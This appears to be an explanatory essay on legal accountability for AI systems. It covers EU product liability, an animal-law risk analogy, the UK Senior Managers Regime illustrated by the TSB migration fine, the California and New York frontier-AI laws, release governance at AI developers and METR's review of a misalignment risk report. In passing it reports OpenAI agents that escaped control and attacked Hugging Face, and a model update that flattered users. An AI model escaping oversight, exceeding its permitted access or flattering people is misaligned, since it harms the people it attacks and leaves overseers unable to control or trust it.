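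Schneier suggests instead that companies should answer for AI as they do for human staff. An employer generally pays for an employee's careless mistakes even if it chose and trained the employee well. Under this standard, the hospital would pay whenever its triage AI made an error that a careful nurse would have avoided. This would treat nurses and AI equally, but it would be too lenient wherever AI can easily do better than a careful person.

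For physical injuries, strict liability seems the better rule, because the developer usually has the evidence and the means to spread the cost. The objection about safer systems is serious, but courts can largely answer it by comparing a system with the realistic alternative when they decide whether it is defective. Negligence law is still needed for claims against deployers, which often make the decisions that turn a software fault into an injury. The Directive leaves those claims to national law.

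### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center think one rule will not suit every system. They propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). The idea comes from medieval English law on animals, which had different rules for safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves.

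| Risk | Somebody can answer for the system | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Pomeranian: New York City's business advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| Higher | Pit bull: emergency triage or a self-driving car | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

Liability for AI systems can be compared to the law's treatment of animals. The owner of a Pomeranian has to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. The owner of a pit bull has the same duties, but pit bulls also need closer regulation. The law mostly tolerates foxes, while medieval England exterminated its wolves. Even if an AI system were treated like a fox, someone who knowingly shared a malicious model could still be liable.

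The scheme is useful because it separates danger from control, which legislators often conflate. It also implies that the law should classify uses, as the AI Act largely does, because the same language model could pose little danger in a recipe app and much more in an emergency room.

The wolf category is the weak part of Farrar's analogy. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they were closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves, although Farrar presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. If losing control of a system moved it into the wolf category, where nobody answers for it, the worst failures of control would carry the least liability. Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who loses an animal remains its keeper, and can still be liable for what it does, until somebody else takes it on. A similar rule for AI would keep the developer or deployer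 responsible for an escaped agent, so very few agents would count as wolves.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

All these laws work less well if the party with the legal duty lacks the technical evidence. The hospital must monitor the triage system, but it probably cannot see the model or the developer's tests. It might notice that more patients are deteriorating in the waiting room but be unable to trace this to the update.

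The triage company may have the same problem, because many companies build products on another firm's general-purpose model. If that firm changed its model in June, the triage company might not know exactly what had changed, although it would still be the manufacturer in the patient's claim. The Directive requires a defendant to disclose only evidence that it holds, and the European Union leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. To get that evidence, the patient could also sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a defective component, but she would first need some reason to think that the model was at fault.

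The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. But the agreement is for the developer's benefit and does not give the hospital or the patient a right to see anything.

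The patient also has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act requires the hospital to keep the system's logs for only six months, unless another law, such as one on medical records, requires more. If she sues after two years, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the record of how the system ranked her. The court could not presume a defect on the ground that the developer had withheld that record, because the developer might never have had it. A hospital that expects to explain its decisions should keep the logs for at least three years, along with a record of which software version was running each day.

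## Naming a responsible executive: British banks and frontier AI companies

The liability laws in California and the EU apply mainly to organisations. A company can pay damages under them without anyone learning which manager made the decision that caused the harm. British banking law requires banks to name in advance the executive who will answer for each part of the business.

### How the Senior Managers Regime works

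The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis left little confidence in the oversight of banks. A bank normally needs a regulator's approval before an executive takes a senior role. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are safe and sound. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) explains that the bank submits a statement of responsibilities with each application, setting out the areas the person will manage. These statements partly solve the problem of many hands, because regulators know who is responsible for each area before anything goes wrong.

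If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* describes the test as an objective one, which compares the manager's actions with what a reasonable manager with the same "role, responsibilities and knowledge" would have done. This is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a careful manager is not liable even if the bank fails its customers badly.

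### TSB's computer migration

The first penalty for breaking the regime's Senior Manager Conduct Rules came in April 2023, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. It concerned a computer migration five years earlier at TSB, a British retail bank. The system was not AI, but the executive in charge had to decide, as anyone who buys an AI system must, whether to believe a supplier who said a complicated system was ready.

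TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and run the platform with 85 subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015. His statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

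#### What TSB knew before the migration

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) records plenty of warnings. TSB had planned to migrate in November 2017 but was not ready. Its new plan put much more weight on testing and included 15 principles meant to limit risk. That plan also fell behind schedule, and in January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that an April migration would probably mean departing from three of the principles.

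TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and they had problems. In October 2017 a group of executives, including Abarca, reported that testing had missed defects that caused some of the incidents, and that recovery had been too slow. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest of the bank.

The later tests had a serious gap too. A 2019 review by the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board had commissioned, found that the load tests covered only one of the two data centres that would serve customers.

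#### What assurance Abarca accepted

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that the platform was nearly ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt comfortable that they would reveal no "cause for concern". Three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed that they were ready, and the fourth did so on 10 April. In their confirmations, all but one of the four mentioned tasks or tests still to be done.

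SABIS completed its outstanding tests on 17 April, and Abarca signed a statement for the board the same day. The statement dealt with SABIS in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration, but its papers did not include SABIS's letter, so even directors who read the whole memorandum would not have seen the caveats.

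#### What went wrong, and what he should have done

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but many customers couldn't use their accounts online, by phone or in the app, and all 550 branches had problems. Going back to Lloyds's computers was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

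The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, which was partly a statement of what SABIS expected to happen. He should have:

- had TSB reassess SABIS after the early services failed
- established which preparations SABIS and its critical subcontractors had actually finished
- found out whether SABIS was properly checking those subcontractors
- obtained further formal assurance once the tests were complete, before the board's decision on 18 April

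None of this required him to inspect the code himself. He had to ask SABIS harder questions and wait for the answers.

The PRA started from 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, and took off 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million in a joint action, according to the Bank of England's announcement of his fine.

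### Applying the regime to AI

Suppose a bank buys a fraud detection system from a vendor that built it on another company's general-purpose model. The responsible executive is in Abarca's position, with a letter from the vendor that depends on assurances from the model's developer. The TSB decision suggests that this executive should ask which tests the vendor ran on the exact version the bank is installing, and whether those tests included cases like those of the bank's customers. The job is harder with an AI system because the developer may change the model after the executive has signed.

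British regulators have chosen to apply the existing regime to AI rather than write special rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need when they rely on AI. The FCA replied by pointing to its 2024 update, which set out how the regime applies to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

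The FCA's own review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, followed in July. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the review found that the regime works well where AI helps a person decide, but comes under strain as systems act more independently and become harder to explain. The review recommended clearer guidance on reasonable steps. It also predicted that bank employees will move from making decisions to supervising systems that make them. People did this kind of work badly in many of the oversight experiments.

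The FCA's guidance, published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice in the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and resilience to disruption, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle complained that it does little to clarify what regulators expect (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Examples are harder than a checklist to follow without thinking, but an executive who faces a personal fine can fairly expect to know roughly what conduct is acceptable. On 24 November the FCA added a page of expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

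Some failures will not fit a regime that makes each executive responsible for part of one bank. If 20 banks use the same model and it develops the same fault at all of them, 20 executives might each show that they took reasonable steps. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that regulators can no longer supervise only firm by firm. The UK has a separate regime for overseeing service providers that many financial firms depend on, and that regime could in principle cover an AI developer.

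### Independent validation in American banks

Abarca's board relied on people who had an interest in migrating. American bank supervisors have long tried to prevent the same conflict of interest when banks check the mathematical models they use to price loans and measure risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which told banks to have models validated by people who neither built nor used them.

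The guidance centred on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find a model's weaknesses, the independence to report them, and the standing in the bank to get changes made. Validators were expected to check whether the reasoning behind a model was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance also covered models bought from vendors, so a bank could not rely on the seller's tests alone.

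The validators still work for the bank, which can ignore or understaff them, but supervisors from outside the bank can examine their work and notice if this happens. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new version still covers conventional credit-scoring models, but a bank that uses an AI agent to handle customers' complaints has to decide for itself how far the same principles apply.

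### What California and New York require of AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, have no equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime, but California and New York have passed laws specifically about them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor and legislature agreed to rewrite to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

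| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious safety risks, and requires an anonymous reporting channel | No protections of its own |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
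| Makes a named executive personally answerable | No | No |

A safety framework describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. Each company largely writes its own, and can make it easy to comply with by promising little. Publishing the framework still helps a regulator, because a court can compare the company's conduct with any specific promise in it.

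California's reporting duty covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify as a reportable incident on some other ground.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have required each developer to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Regulators would have known whom to call, but the bill would not have exposed those people to a penalty. For a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas Abarca's fine was about 10% of his annual income.

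### Who approves a release

The companies' own documents say who decides. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, assigns this decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff first reviews the evidence on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive can reject that recommendation and accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

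The framework focuses on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users involved no such danger, and OpenAI named nobody in its account of that release. Florida's claim against Sam Altman may eventually give a fuller answer about who is responsible.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. The officer also receives staff reports that the company may be breaking the policy. If the two executives judge that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards, they must share their reasons with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before going ahead with the model.

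Both arrangements name someone with the authority to say no, a role that was missing when OpenAI's agents kept running in June 2026. But the company chooses these people and can rewrite the policy. A British bank's senior managers also have strong reasons to want a launch to succeed, but a regulator can refuse to approve them, demand their records and fine them.

### Who checks the answer

Anthropic has let outsiders examine one of its most important safety claims. It had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, published its assessment of that claim in October as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

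METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for the next release because a conclusion that depends on limited abilities will stop holding as the models improve.

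METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public report were in a similar position to TSB's directors, who saw the conclusion but not the letter it was based on. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR examples that could have damaged its reputation. METR could criticise the report but could not make Anthropic change anything.

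Outside checks also depend on what a company's staff feel able to tell the checkers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

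The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that builds dangerous models has good reasons to control sensitive information, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while doing valuable work. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators unless they know exactly what the three did wrong. SB 53 may not reassure them, because it protects certain disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but does not mention outside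 evaluators such as METR.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make some of these checks compulsory. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their offices. The law would let the government block a risky training run, and it would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

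David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies can often afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business, and Anthropic would presumably have more influence than most companies over how the rules were written.

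The objection is strongest against fixed costs such as paperwork and resident evaluators. It applies less to the power to block training or the compulsory wait, which would mostly restrain whichever company was ahead, arguably Anthropic in November 2026. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A rule may be sensible even if the person proposing it would benefit, but their interest in it is a good reason for somebody else to draft it.

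The proposals would give outsiders much more power to question a developer, and blocking a training run would hurt the developer more than a $1 million penalty. But these measures are aimed at companies, and Amodei's plan would not settle whether the executive who approved a dangerous release should be penalized personally.

### Would personal liability help?

The best argument for naming a responsible executive is that it gives a particular person a reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who took the risk may already have collected a bonus and left. If OpenAI's executives had been held to the standard set in the TSB case, whoever approved restarting the hacking tests would have had to ask what caused the previous takeover and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Staff in two parts of the company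 could have answered the second question.

Fines as small as Abarca's probably do little to make managers careful. Suppose an executive will get a £100,000 bonus for launching on time and thinks there is a one in ten chance of a fine of £81,620. The expected fine is about £8,000, far less than the bonus. Managers may worry more about losing their careers and about a public notice that describes their mistakes in detail. British regulators can also ban a manager from the industry, which no AI regulator in California or New York can do.

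Naming one responsible person can make that person a scapegoat. TSB's risk staff, internal auditors and consultants had all examined the migration, the board oversaw it, and another senior manager shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules. Yet Abarca is the only TSB executive known to have been fined. I still would not call him a moral crumple zone.

He had the power to stop the migration and had helped postpone it in 2017, so Elish's term, which fits people who could not have changed the outcome, does not describe him. It could describe a head of safety at a frontier developer who was named as the responsible executive while the chief executive kept control of the launch date. A statement of responsibilities is fair only if it names the person who can refuse a launch.

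Liability can also produce paperwork that protects managers better than customers. TSB's executives signed statements of readiness that were identical apart from Abarca's extra paragraph, and consultants wrote more than 40 reports. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the British government reports complaints that the annual certificates banks issue to staff below senior manager level have become a formality. It wants to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by replacing the detailed law on statements of responsibilities with requirements set by regulators. A bill to make such changes was before Parliament in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Cutting forms seems reasonable as long as a regulator can still find out who was in charge.

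The most worrying side effect of personal liability is that it may discourage written warnings. The legal test takes account of what a manager knew, so executives may prefer not to receive such warnings, and staff may learn not to send them. The TSB decision partly removes this incentive, since the PRA penalised Abarca for failing to find things out. But that approach works only if a regulator can later discover what the executive should have asked, which usually requires records and employees who are willing to talk. An AI law that made executives personally liable could leave regulators knowing less than they do now if staff were afraid to speak to evaluators.
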